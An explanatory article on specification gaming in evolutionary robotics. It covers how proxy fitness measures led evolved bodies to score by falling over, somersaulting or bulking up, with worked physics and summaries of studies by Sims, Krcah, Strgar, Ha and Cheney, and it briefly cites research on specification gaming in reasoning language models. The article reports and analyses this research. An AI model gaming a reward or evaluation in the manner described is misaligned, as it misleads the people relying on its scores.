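# Specification gaming in evolutionary robotics: how the fitness measure shapes the bodies that evolve

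## How does artificial evolution design a robot's body?

Evolutionary robotics uses a computer program to evolve robots instead of having a person design them. The program generates many random designs, tests each one, keeps those with the best scores, makes altered copies of them, and then tests the copies in the same way. The International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) treats the field as a branch of artificial life research and defines it as the evolution of a robot's shape (its morphology), its behaviour, or both. Some of these robots exist only in simulation, but others are built. A few years after the first famous virtual creatures, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used the same principles to evolve machines that people could physically build.

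The program scores each design using a fitness measure (also called a fitness function) and uses that single number to choose which designs to copy. The score usually stands in for a goal that the designer cannot define exactly. When a design scores high without achieving that goal, researchers call it specification gaming. Because the search can change the robot's body as well as its behaviour, the results can look very odd.

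### One turn of the loop

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) explains how a computer supplies them. The program copies a data structure in memory and makes random changes to the copy. For selection it uses a fitness measure, which the paper compares to a horse breeder who pairs the fastest animals in the hope of faster foals. But unlike the algorithm, which selects only on the fitness score, a breeder also looks at the horse and would notice an abnormal body.

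The best-known example is still Karl Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), a four-minute video of block creatures that swim, walk, jump and compete for a cube. Each creature starts as a genome, which is a directed graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows. Each node specifies the dimensions of a rigid block, the type of joint that connects it to its parent block, and how far that joint can turn. Each arrow specifies where the next block attaches, at what angle and scale, and whether it is a mirror image. Two arrows from a body node to the same leg node produce a pair of legs. An arrow from a node back to itself produces a chain of segments, and a limit stored in the node stops the chain.

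Each node contains a smaller graph that controls its block. This graph takes in joint angles, contacts and the direction of a light, passes them through simple units (sums, products, oscillators), and sends the results to the joints as forces. Copying a leg therefore also copies its controller. Sims capped the force at each joint in proportion to the cross-section of the blocks it connects, while mass grows with volume. Doubling a creature's length, width and height therefore makes it eight times as heavy but its joints only four times as strong.

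The program grows the body from the graph, then checks whether it is worth a full simulation. A creature gets zero fitness if it has more than a set number of blocks, or if its blocks still overlap after a short simulation that tries to push them apart. The program simulates the rest for about 10 seconds of virtual time, either on land with gravity and friction or in water with drag and no gravity.

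Sims then scored each swimming creature by its speed, meaning the distance its centre of mass travelled per unit of time, but he had to refine this simple measure. He used the greatest distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles would gain little, and gave extra weight to the last part of the trial, so that one strong push at the start would not win. On land, he also had to stop creatures from picking up speed by falling over.

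Populations typically held 300 creatures. The 60 with the highest scores survived, and their offspring filled the other 240 places, with higher scorers producing more offspring. About 40 per cent of the offspring had one parent, 30 per cent mixed the nodes of two parents, and 30 per cent came from grafting part of one parent's graph onto another's. Mutation changed the numbers in the graph, more often by small amounts than large ones, and occasionally added a node or pointed an arrow at a different node.

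A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a 32-processor supercomputer of the day and, by simple arithmetic, went through some 24,000 creatures. Sims considered having a person score every trial but thought it would take too much patience, so he inspected only the most successful creatures from each run.

Such numbers are possible only in simulation. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of small robots called e-pucks, gives the usual reason, that testing thousands of controllers on physical machines is impractical. It also raises the usual worry that the search may end up relying on simulator flaws with no counterpart in the real world. The difference between how a design behaves in simulation and how it behaves once built is called the reality gap.

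### Blocks, voxels and encodings

Sims's creatures belong to the older family of evolved bodies, made of rigid blocks with joints. The other common family is soft and made of voxels, small cubes of material on a grid. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) used a grid of 10 by 10 by 10 positions, each either empty or filled with one of four materials. Two of the materials act as muscle, changing volume by 20 per cent in a fixed rhythm, one expanding while the other contracts. The other two are passive, one soft and one stiff. These robots have no separate controller, since the rhythm is fixed and the placement of the muscle determines how the robot moves. Each robot's basic score was how far its centre of mass had shifted after ten muscle cycles.

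Other voxel systems do have a controller. In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025), a neural network with 32 hidden neurons drives two-dimensional robots, and each mutation changes either the network or a single voxel. Searching for body and controller together is called co-optimisation. A new body inherits a controller tuned to the old one and may score badly for that reason alone. *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026) describes a common remedy, in which an inner loop gives each new body a period of learning while the outer loop searches over bodies.

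An encoding is the rule that turns a genome into a body. A direct encoding lists every part. For the voxel grid used by Cheney and colleagues, it needs five numbers per position, one for whether a voxel exists and four that compete to set its material, so the genome has 5,000 numbers. The review *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) points out that such a genome holds as much information as the design, which quickly becomes unmanageable on a fine grid.

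A generative encoding describes patterns instead. Cheney and colleagues used a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network of mathematical functions. For each of the thousand positions, the program feeds the network the x, y and z coordinates and the distance from the centre. One output determines whether there is a voxel there, and the largest of four other outputs sets its material. If the result forms separate pieces, only the most central one counts as the robot. A bell-shaped function in the network tends to produce symmetry, and a sine wave tends to produce repetition.

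In 35 runs of 1,000 generations with each encoding, the CPPN robots ended up far faster than the directly encoded ones. They had large patches of one material that worked together like tissue. The directly encoded robots barely improved, and at the end they still looked like random mixtures of materials, with neighbouring voxels often working against each other.

Sims's graph is also a generative encoding, since one leg node can produce many legs. In both systems, a small mutation can lengthen every limb at once or turn half the body into muscle. This is a large part of why evolution finds good walkers with such encodings. Presumably it finds anything else that scores well just as quickly.

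### What the designer wants and what the computer scores

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing the designer wants. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why proxies are hard to avoid: the true objective may be achieved too rarely to guide a search, or it may be too hard to specify. "Walks well" is too hard to specify, and in a population of random block piles it is also achieved too rarely to guide a search.

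In this example, U is how good a design really is by the designer's own standards, and F is the fitness measure. If the designer wants a robot that can keep travelling, U might be the distance it would cover in ten minutes. Simulating ten minutes takes a lot of computing time, so F is the average speed over a 10-second trial. The three invented designs are A, a four-legged walker; B, a slow crawler; and C, a coiled body that makes one enormous leap and then lies still.

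| Design | Distance in the trial | F (average speed) | U (distance in ten minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, walker | 3 m | 0.3 m/s | 180 m |
| B, crawler | 2 m | 0.2 m/s | 120 m |
| C, leaper | 5 m | 0.5 m/s | 5 m |

F ranks A and B in the same order as U, so a designer who had seen only walkers and crawlers would have good reason to trust it. But C has the highest F and the lowest U. If the designs start in equal numbers and reproduce in proportion to F, with no mutation and with offspring replacing their parents, copies of C make up about 92 per cent of the population after five generations. Average F rises from 0.33 to 0.48 metres per second, while average U drops from about 102 metres to about 19. A designer who looks only at the curve of F sees steady progress. Mutation makes the problem worse, because from then on most new variants are variants of the leap.

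C is a case of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which studies language models, gives two conditions, that the developers or users did not intend the action and that it scores highly on the evaluation. The leaper meets both. Neither condition requires an intention to cheat, so both can apply to a pile of blocks, which has no intentions and changes by random mutation. A strange body that really does travel for ten minutes is a success, however surprising it looks. Krakovna and colleagues place welcome and unwelcome surprises on one spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell them apart, so somebody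 has to look at the design and judge U.

The general form of the problem is Goodhart's law, familiar as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 and observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with rewording the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing the new wording.

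Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. Two of them require only selection on a proxy, which is what an evolutionary algorithm does. In the regressional mechanism, the proxy F equals the goal U plus some error, so selecting high values of F also selects large errors. In the extremal mechanism, selection pushes into a region where the relation between F and U no longer holds. The leaper is an example of the extremal mechanism. The relation held for walkers and crawlers, but nobody had checked it for leapers.

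The amount of damage depends on the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi consider a case where U and the error both follow bell curves. If the two are independent and U has three times the variance of the error, then the average U among designs with F above some high threshold m is about three quarters of m. Harder selection still raises U, though by less than it raises F, even as the correlation between F and U among the selected designs falls towards zero. They call this case benign. In their strong case, the error can take rare, enormous values and large errors go together with low U, so raising the threshold drives average U towards its minimum. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an intermediate case, in which optimising the proxy first improves the true objective and later harms it. The popular wording is therefore too strong as a universal law. For evolved bodies, the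 question is whether some reachable design combines a huge error with a small U, as the leaper does.

### Where the error comes from

The simplest source of specification gaming is a measure that rewards the wrong thing. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the red block over. The simulated physics and the arithmetic were correct, but the bottom face can be raised without stacking the block. The leaper and Sims's falling creatures are examples of the same problem.

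A measure can also reward something the designer wants but omit something else the designer values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about this case. In its model, the designer values several attributes of the world, the proxy measure counts only some of them, and limited resources force a trade-off among them all. If optimisation settles on a final state, every uncounted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because, if an uncounted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly to increase a counted one. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

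The theorem depends on that trade-off. If extra material makes a robot neither faster nor slower, for instance, selection doesn't control how much it has. Lehman and colleagues report an extreme example from optics of what can happen when nothing penalizes extra material. An evolved lens system met the formal specification and beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Any optical engineer would have ruled that out, which is probably why nobody had thought to include a thickness limit in the specification.

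The remaining source is a simulator that computes the wrong physics. F may then be the right formula, such as distance over time, but be applied to a distance that no real body would cover. Sims also had this problem, with swimmers that gained energy from errors in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues regard such bugs as false assumptions in the specification, usually about details the designer never considered. Selection makes a small bug matter more than it would in ordinary engineering, because even if the bug affects only one design in a thousand, that design can get the top score and reproduce.

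Fixing a bad measure or a missing penalty means changing F, while fixing bad physics means changing the simulator. Dharna and colleagues sort their own cases by whether the reward or the environment was at fault, but they call the boundary fuzzy because the two together specify the task. For example, if joints never break in a simulator, one could equally say that the physics is wrong or that the fitness measure lacks a penalty for breakage.

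## Why do creatures bred for speed or height become towers that fall over?

The physics in Sims's simulation of falling creatures was sound, so the fault lay in the fitness measure. Lehman and colleagues, who published first-hand accounts from Sims and many others, describe his early attempts to evolve movement on land. Each creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve clever limbs or snake-like motions to push themselves along. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over when the trial began. Some turned the fall into a somersault, which kept them moving forward for longer.

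Sims's 1994 paper mentions only the falling. The height, the stiffness and the somersaults come from the later account, which includes pictures of one creature before and during its fall. Sims's website links to a video with "bloopers", outtakes that show unexpected ways of cheating.

### What a falling rod scores

A body that starts its trial upright has potential energy that its muscles did not supply. The program builds the body in whatever posture the genome describes, and the score does not penalize height. Falling turns the stored energy into motion.

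The simplest tower is a uniform rod of height h standing on its foot. Its centre of mass is halfway up, at h/2. If the rod tips over and the foot stays where it is, the centre of mass ends up on the floor, h/2 to the side of where it began. *Toy models for the falling chimney* treats a toppling chimney in the same way, as a uniform stick turning about its base. If θ is the angle of lean from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the rod's angular acceleration is

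(3g / 2h) × sin θ

Integrating this from a standing start gives the angular speed ω at any lean:

ω² = (3g / h) × (1 − cos θ)

When the rod lands, θ is 90 degrees and ω is √(3g/h). The tip is a distance h from the foot, so it hits the floor at √(3gh). That is faster than a stone dropped from the same height, which lands at √(2gh).

The table gives the results for four heights. The fall times assume that the rod starts at rest with a lean of one degree.

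| Height of rod | Sideways shift of centre of mass | Average speed over 10 s | Time to fall | Speed of tip at landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.05 m/s | 1.4 s | 5.4 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m | 0.10 m/s | 1.9 s | 7.7 m/s |
| 4 m | 2 m | 0.20 m/s | 2.7 s | 10.8 m/s |
| 8 m | 4 m | 0.40 m/s | 3.9 s | 15.3 m/s |

The rods in this table fall without any motor or controller. The score in the third column is h/20, so a child that is ten per cent taller than its parent scores ten per cent more. Taller rods take longer to fall, but only in proportion to the square root of their height, and even the 8-metre rod lands six seconds before time runs out.

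Suppose a population contains a 1-metre tower and a creature that shuffles along at 3 centimetres per second. In ten seconds the shuffler covers 30 centimetres, while the tower's centre of mass moves 50 centimetres as it falls. If the tower's descendants grow ten per cent taller each generation, then after ten generations they are 2.6 metres tall and are credited with 1.3 metres of travel. To keep up, the shuffler's descendants would have to move more than four times as fast as their ancestor. That would take coordinated changes to the body and the controller, whereas a taller tower needs a larger value for one number in the genome. In Sims's system, mutations were also typically scaled to the number they changed, so a ten per cent gain was as easy for a 5-metre tower as for a 1-metre one.

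Larger creatures are weaker for their weight in his simulator, but this weakness doesn't slow a body that only falls. Stiffness probably helped too, because a rigid tower turns about its foot in one piece, which moves its centre of mass sideways by the full h/2. A tower with slack joints would crumple where it stood, and its centre of mass would drop without moving far to the side.

The tip's high speed at landing adds nothing directly to the score, because the tip is moving straight down and Sims ignored vertical motion. But at that speed the tower still has a lot of energy when it reaches the floor. A body that can roll or tumble can turn some of that energy into more travel, which is presumably how the somersaults evolved.

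### Letting the creatures settle first

Sims kept ground speed as the score but changed when scoring began. Before each trial on land, he ran the simulation with no muscle forces and no friction until the height of the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum. A thin tower fell before the trial started, so the fall did not count towards its score.

Sims didn't explain why he switched friction off, but the mechanics suggest a reason. On a frictionless floor, gravity and the push of the ground both act vertically, so nothing can move the centre of mass sideways. When a tower falls from rest, its foot slides out from under it and its centre of mass drops straight down. With friction, it would tip to one side and could still be rolling when scoring began.

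The fix doesn't require a height limit or a judgement about which bodies count as towers. It does affect creatures that walk, because one whose legs go limp has to start from a slumped position. In principle, a tower with a broad enough foot could still get around the fix by staying upright through the settling period and then tipping itself over with its muscles.

Sims met the problem again in his 1994 contests between pairs of creatures. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to get control of it. The first creature's fitness was 1 + (d2 − d1)/(d1 + d2), where d1 and d2 are the two creatures' final distances from the cube, with an adjustment for creatures that surrounded the cube. A creature could quickly make d1 small by falling onto the cube. Sims thought this inelegant, so he let the bodies settle first, as before, and started each creature under a plane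 that sloped up and away from the cube, so that taller bodies had to start further back.

Under the second measure, if the plane rises at 45 degrees, for example, a thin upright tower of height h has to stand at least h behind the plane's lower edge. When it falls forward, its tip lands on that edge at best, so extra height gives no extra reach. Even so, some creatures evolved to reach out while falling forward and land on top of the cube. It is hard to call this cheating in a contest for the cube, since they did get it and only Sims's taste ruled the method out.

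A designer can also penalise falling in the fitness measure. Azarbadegan, Broz and Nehaniv did this with physics-based penalties in *Evolving Sims's creatures for bipedal gait*, and they report two-legged bodies with a stepping gait. They also biased the bodies towards specialised limbs and rewarded creatures for carrying something while they moved, so the effect of the penalties alone is unclear from this result.

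### A repair that made the bodies taller

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, wanted creatures that jump as high as possible. Lehman and colleagues report that he tried two fitness measures. The first was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, and occasionally a tall tower that scored well without moving.

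This measure adds standing height to jumping height, so a creature can score well without jumping. If a 15-centimetre jumper has its centre of gravity halfway up, a 7-centimetre jump raises that point to about 14.5 centimetres. A motionless column 29 centimetres tall has its centre of gravity at the same height, and each extra centimetre of column adds half a centimetre to the score.

So Krcah changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that was closest to the ground at the start of the test. Static towers no longer scored well, because their lowest block never rises. In the next set of experiments, some creatures scored almost ten times higher than before, and they were also extremely tall.

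When Krcah watched the creatures, he saw that they were falling over rather than jumping, although their scores alone had looked like a great improvement in jumping. Each had a few large blocks, something like a head, on top of a long thin pole. At the start, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and began to fall head first. As it fell it somersaulted, which swung the foot up into the air. The score was the height of the foot, because the foot was the block that had started lowest. If the tenfold gain is relative to the earlier 7-centimetre jumps, the foot reached about 70 centimetres, and the pole must have been roughly that long.

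The falling head powers the swing. If nearly all the mass is in the head, the centre of mass starts near the top of the pole and finishes near the floor, which releases far more energy than a light pole needs to swing upwards. A uniform rod that turned upside down and balanced on its other end would have its centre of mass back at h/2, where it started, so the fall would leave no energy for the swing. A longer pole carries the foot higher, so selection again favours height.

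Krcah's revised fitness measure no longer rewarded standing tall, but it still rewarded long bodies that could turn over. It also tracked a single block for the whole test and did not require the rest of the body to be off the ground when that block was at its highest.

Other formulas also measure only one consequence of a jump, and some other movement can usually produce the same consequence. One of Sims's measures of jumping was the greatest height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, a pole with its head on the floor and its foot in the air scores nothing. A tall body could still gain a little by swinging its foot up while its head was still falling. Another option is to measure how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting height. Static towers would score zero, and a flipping pole would score only for the lift from its kick. But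 a body that started folded flat on the floor and then straightened up would score without jumping.

### Towers with trained controllers

Towers might win only because their early competitors can't walk. Creatures start a run with random controllers, so falling is the best that any of them can do. If every new body came with a well-trained controller, legged creatures should have a fair chance.

In *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024) built a system that comes close to testing this. Their robots are two-dimensional triangular lattices of up to 168 masses connected by up to 453 springs. Some springs are passive. The others work as muscles, and a neural network changes their resting length by up to 10 per cent in either direction. The simulator is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change to any number in the network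 would alter the distance the robot travels, then adjust all the numbers at once to increase that distance.

Every robot began with a random network and went through 35 of these learning steps, each with a 4-second trial. Its fitness was the furthest its centre of mass moved forward in any one trial. In each generation, the population of 10,000 robots produced 10,000 mutated offspring, the program trained the offspring, and the fitter half of the combined 20,000 survived. Over 1,000 generations, a single run tested about 10 million designs, far more than any earlier study that Strgar and colleagues list.

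Towers evolved despite the training. Strgar and colleagues describe these "leaning towers" as tall, unstable bodies that oscillate until they tip over. Training didn't prevent them because learning and the selection of bodies used the same fitness measure. Rocking until it topples may well be the best way for a tall, thin body to move its centre of mass forward in 4 seconds, and training found controllers that made bodies do this.

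One explanation for why the towers persisted is that evolution had reached a local optimum, a design that small changes can hardly improve except by exaggerating it. Once a population contains leaning towers, a slightly taller tower falls slightly further and scores more. A walking body would need a different shape, a different arrangement of muscles, and a gait that carries it as far as its parent falls. Intermediate bodies that are too stable to fall but still walk poorly score less than their parents and disappear.

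Some details of the set-up probably favoured towers further. Offspring did not inherit their parents' trained networks, so a walker's offspring had to learn to walk from scratch in 35 training steps, while a tower's offspring only had to learn to rock. On flat ground, the simulator also stopped any mass completely when it touched the floor. This rule, which Strgar and colleagues call a no-slip condition, makes the foot of a tower behave much like the fixed hinge in the rod calculation. They describe no settling period before scoring.

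Short trials also favour falling. A falling rod of height h covers h/2 however long the trial lasts, so its average speed over T seconds is h/(2T). A walker with a steady speed v loses to any rod taller than 2Tv. At 5 centimetres per second, a walker loses to rods taller than 1 metre in a 10-second trial and taller than 40 centimetres in a 4-second trial. In a ten-minute trial, only rods taller than 60 metres would beat it. Longer trials are harder to run here, though, because the memory the program needs to calculate the adjustments grows with the number of simulated time steps.

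Towers did not take over on flat terrain, where robots often evolved three or four legs and the best designs' performance after training kept improving. One possible reason is that the lattice was only 13 rows of triangles high, so a tower would eventually run out of room to grow while a gait could still get better.

### Did the towers make the robots smaller?

The robots in these flat-ground runs shrank over the generations. The average robot went from 176 springs in the first generation to 63 in the last, the largest from about 363 to 84, and the best from 80 to 55. Strgar and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the leaning towers.

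A population can evolve taller bodies with fewer springs because a tower is thin. A column that spans the full height of the lattice and is two triangles wide needs only 53 of the possible 453 springs.

Strgar and colleagues also consider that robots with fewer muscles may be easier to train, in which case selection would favour small bodies whether or not they fell over. To check this, they ranked the 70,000 random robots that had started the seven flat-ground runs by size and by fitness. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.08, where −1 would mean that smaller robots were always fitter and 0 that size made no difference. With so many robots this is statistically significant, but it is very weak. The researchers point out that even a slight advantage could add up over many generations. The fittest robots in the first generation were fairly small, with 80 springs on average against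 176 for the whole population.

The mutation rate may also have made large robots adapt more slowly. Each mutation flipped about one triangle of the body on average, whatever the body's size, so a small robot might gain something like a leg from one or two mutations, while a large robot would need many. The controller may have contributed too. In the final generation, the largest robots had a smaller share of active springs than the rest, and Strgar and colleagues suggest that their neural control method may have been unable to control large bodies with many independent muscles.

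These explanations are compatible, and the experiments don't separate them. The correlation describes random robots before any selection, so it can't show what kept bodies small in generation 500. A run in which towers could not score, for instance because the robots had to settle before being scored, would show how much bodies still shrank without them. None of the ten runs did this, so although the towers are well described, how much they contributed to the decline from 176 springs to 63 is unknown.

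### A tall walker that falls at the exit

Other kinds of search can also produce this body. Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, used a learning algorithm to adjust the leg sizes of simulated walkers together with their controllers. In each round, the algorithm drew 192 combinations of leg sizes and network weights from a set of bell curves and tested each one 16 times. It then shifted the curves towards the values that had scored well. Individual designs don't survive and reproduce in this method, although Ha notes that it is closely related to some evolutionary algorithms.

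Ha allowed each leg dimension to change by at most 75 per cent of its original value. When the legs of a four-legged walker called Ant could change within that limit, its average score over ten runs rose from 3,139 to 5,267. In the one run for which Ha lists the dimensions, seven of the twelve leg parts grew to between 164 and 174 per cent of their original length, just under the maximum of 175. Longer legs evidently help a walker that really walks, so an increase in length isn't always a sign of gaming.

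Ha warns that the method can produce unrealistic designs without this limit, and his outtakes include examples. When he removed the constraints, the algorithm usually lengthened the rear legs early in training, so that the walker tumbled further along the course and collected more reward. He also tried letting each adjustment multiply the size of a part, with no upper bound. This made it easier for the algorithm to reach an extremely tall two-legged walker, which completed the course by falling over and landing at the exit, as a rod about as long as the course would.

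The 75 per cent limit kept Ha's walkers recognisable. But as he acknowledges, an algorithm that can only rescale the parts of an existing design can't produce a new kind of body. Sims's system was meant to do that.

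## What bodies evolve when material costs nothing?

A fitness measure based on distance can reward a tower for falling over. It also takes no account of how much material a robot contains, so a robot that really does move can still be wasteful. Cheney and colleagues tested the effect of counting material by evolving soft robots of up to 1,000 voxels under four fitness measures, one with no penalty and three with a penalty term.

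### Three ways to charge for a body

All four measures were based on the distance a robot travelled, and three of them also included a penalty. The first penalty increased with the number of voxels in the robot, which Cheney and colleagues compare to the work of carrying weight. The second increased with the number of muscle voxels, which they compare to the energy an animal spends on contracting its muscles. The third increased with the number of connections (faces where two voxels touch), which they compare to the risk of overheating in a warm climate when an animal has too little surface for its volume. As in the comparison of encodings, each treatment had 35 runs of 1,000 generations. With a population of 30, each run included about 30,000 robots.

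All three penalties use the same formula:

fitness = distance × (1 − metric / maximum)

For the voxel cost, the metric is the number of voxels and the maximum is 1,000. A robot with 400 voxels therefore scores 60 per cent of the distance it travels. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical robots.

| Robot | Voxels | Distance (body lengths) | Score without cost | Score with voxel cost | Distance per 100 voxels |
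|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 × 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 400 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 × 0.60 = 1.80 | 0.75 |
| Small | 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 × 0.95 = 1.90 | 4.0 |

When the fitness measure ignores material, the large robot wins by one body length. If material counts, the large robot comes last and would have to travel 19 body lengths to tie with the small one. The small robot then narrowly beats the medium one, which would win if it travelled 3.2 body lengths instead of 3.0.

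Because the formula multiplies, the penalty for adding a voxel grows with the number the robot already has. One more voxel lowers the score of a 50-voxel robot by about 0.1 per cent and the score of a 900-voxel robot by 1 per cent. A robot that fills the whole grid scores zero, however fast it moves.

The best size then depends on how much speed the extra material adds. If distance grew in proportion to the number of voxels, a robot with 500 voxels would score highest. If distance grew only with the square root of that number, the best size would be about 333 voxels. If size did not affect distance, the smallest body that could still move would score highest, which is one way to get the few-celled vibrating robots described later among the simulator exploits.

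The connection cost depends on a body's shape as well as its size. A full block has 2,700 connections. Voxels in thin sheets or long limbs have fewer connections each than voxels packed into a lump, so this cost penalizes compact bodies most.

### More voxels, but hardly more speed

Robots evolved without a cost contained more voxels (p < 2 × 10⁻¹³); a difference at least this large would almost never arise by chance if the cost had no effect. The p-value doesn't measure how many more voxels they had, and the paper is inconsistent about which voxels it covers. The main text applies it to voxels in general, while the chart caption applies it to voxels that produce actuation, which would mean muscle. When only muscle carried a cost, the robots used more passive material (p < 0.02), as expected if evolution was replacing muscle with material that carried no cost.

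The speeds differed much less. Cheney and colleagues report that all four treatments performed similarly over the generations, except that robots penalized for muscle had significantly lower final fitness than robots with no penalty (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁵). If those fitness values include the penalty, part of the gap comes from the formula, because a robot with 300 muscle voxels loses 30 per cent of its score even when it travels as far as an unpenalized robot.

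The extra voxels in the no-cost robots seem to have added little distance. A later paper by two of the same researchers and a colleague describes the link between size and distance in these experiments as weak. A weak link can still matter over 1,000 generations, but it doesn't suggest that the robots became bulky because bulk made them much faster.

### Which gaits appeared

Cheney and colleagues watched the evolved robots and used written definitions to sort them consistently by how they moved. They found six common types.

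| Gait | Body | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| L-Walker | Blocky and rectangular, bent into an L | Pivots at the bend as if on a hinge |
| Incher | Sharp spine, with a diagonal boundary between the muscle types | Arches its back to bring the back leg forward, then stretches out |
| Push-Pull | Often a large hind leg, a thin neck and a head | Pushes with the leg, then twists or tips the head to pull |
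| Jitter | Long, mostly one type of muscle | Bounces its back section up and down |
| Jumper | Upright, often one type of muscle | Springs up and falls forward in a controlled way |
| Wings | Two arms | Swings the arms forward, then pushes them down and outwards |

The L-Walker was more common without a voxel cost, while the Jitter, the Jumper and the Wings never evolved in the no-cost runs. There is only weak evidence that the L-Walker is the box that free material should produce. "Without a voxel cost" could refer to the no-cost treatment alone or to all three treatments that put no cost on the total number of voxels, and Cheney and colleagues report no significance test for these counts. The L-Walker also has a working hinge, which a solid cube doesn't have.

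Another experiment in the same paper suggests a different reason why L-Walkers were common. When the researchers varied the number of materials, robots made only of muscle could do little more than jump or bounce. L-Walkers appeared once evolution could combine muscle with one soft passive material. Most of the other gaits became possible only with a second type of muscle. The L-Walker may be an easy gait for evolution to find, and a penalty on voxels may then select against it.

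### Reports of boxes

In *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), the researchers grew robots by repeatedly applying one small neural network to every cell and its neighbours. The three-dimensional robots could fill up to 729 positions in a 9 by 9 by 9 grid. The researchers added a penalty for each living voxel because, in preliminary runs without one, all the robots became box-like.

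With the cost in place, a population of 100 evolved for 300 generations. The resulting robots included flat, almost two-dimensional bodies. Some of these were jumpers, often made of a single type of muscle, that sank down and used the recoil to bounce forward. Cheney and colleagues had also found jumpers only when they imposed a cost. A cost therefore allowed jumpers to evolve in two systems with different encodings, though the evidence for the boxes comes from preliminary runs, not a controlled comparison.

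Two students at Swarthmore College reran the code from the 2013 experiment on a smaller scale, and their results were less consistent. In *Unshackling Unshackling Evolution*, Cassidy evolved robots without any cost in five runs of 300 generations. When he raised the number of materials from four to six, the typical result was a galloping, cube-like creature that used five of the six.

In *Crawling Before Walking*, Segert ran the experiment for 500 generations with and without costs. The best robots were roughly spherical in every condition, with a large mass of muscle in front and a smaller mass of hard passive material behind. This shape evolved even under the voxel cost, although a ball that just touches the walls of the grid fills about 52 per cent of it and so loses about half its score. This is weak evidence that something besides a missing cost helps make these bodies bulky, because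 Segert had only two unconstrained runs and warns that one of them reversed the ranking of his two encodings.

### Why would a robot fill its grid?

The usual explanation is that muscle adds force and nothing rewards leaving a cell empty. This is mechanically plausible, but the argument that follows is an inference, since none of these experiments measured it.

The muscles in the 2013 robots need no fuel, so each added muscle voxel comes with its own supply of energy. An animal that doubled its muscle would have to eat more, but the simulated robot only has to carry the extra weight.

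Extra material still adds weight, because voxels have density in the simulator. Making every part of a robot twice as thick doubles the cross-section of its muscles and roughly doubles their force, but it also doubles the weight they have to move, so thickening alone brings little gain or loss.

A robot that spans the grid can take longer steps than a shorter one because its rows of muscle stretch further. A muscle voxel that grows by 20 per cent in volume gets about 6 per cent longer, so a row of ten stretches by 0.6 of a voxel's width and a row of five by only 0.3. Once the robot spans the grid in all three directions, it can fill the remaining gaps without losing much speed, and in a cubic grid the completely filled body is a cube.

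Topology optimisation, in which a program decides where to put material in a structure, presents a simpler version of this problem. *Volume Overview*, a documentation page for such software, warns that a program set to maximise stiffness with no limit on volume fills the whole design area. Adding material never makes a structure less stiff, so a solid block is the right answer. The answer is less certain for a robot, because a cell full of material can also get in the way.

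A solid cube made of a single muscle type would swell and shrink evenly in all directions, so it would not travel one way rather than another. To move, it needs some asymmetry, such as muscle at one end and passive material at the other.

In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney trained a controller for each of the 1,305,840 workable bodies in a 3 by 3 grid. Neither the number of muscle voxels nor their share of the body determined how well a robot moved. Robots with the same amount of muscle performed very differently depending on where it was. More muscle therefore doesn't always make a robot move better, though three-dimensional robots with a thousand voxels may behave differently from these small two-dimensional ones.

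In *Evolving Soft Robots in Tight Spaces*, Cheney, Bongard and Lipson (2015) studied a task in which bulk hinders the robot. They put each robot in a rigid cage with a round hole in each side. In one set of runs, they scored each robot by the number of voxels it got out of the cage. They also rewarded size directly, because a small robot could have walked out without squeezing.

One of the best robots from these runs filled all 1,331 positions of its 11 by 11 by 11 grid, but it moved only 60 voxels out of the cage. The best escaper had 1,130 voxels and moved 611 of them out. Evolved robots with more voxels tended to escape less successfully, and size accounted for about half of the variation in escape performance (r² = 0.51). A full cube is evidently easy to evolve when size is rewarded, but it was a bad design for this cage. A bulky robot doesn't have this handicap on flat ground, where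 it has nothing to squeeze through.

### Other reasons for bulk

The shape of the grid, as well as free material, could make a robot boxy. The grid has flat sides and square corners, so any body that grows to its limits will look like a box. In a spherical design space, the fullest body would be a ball.

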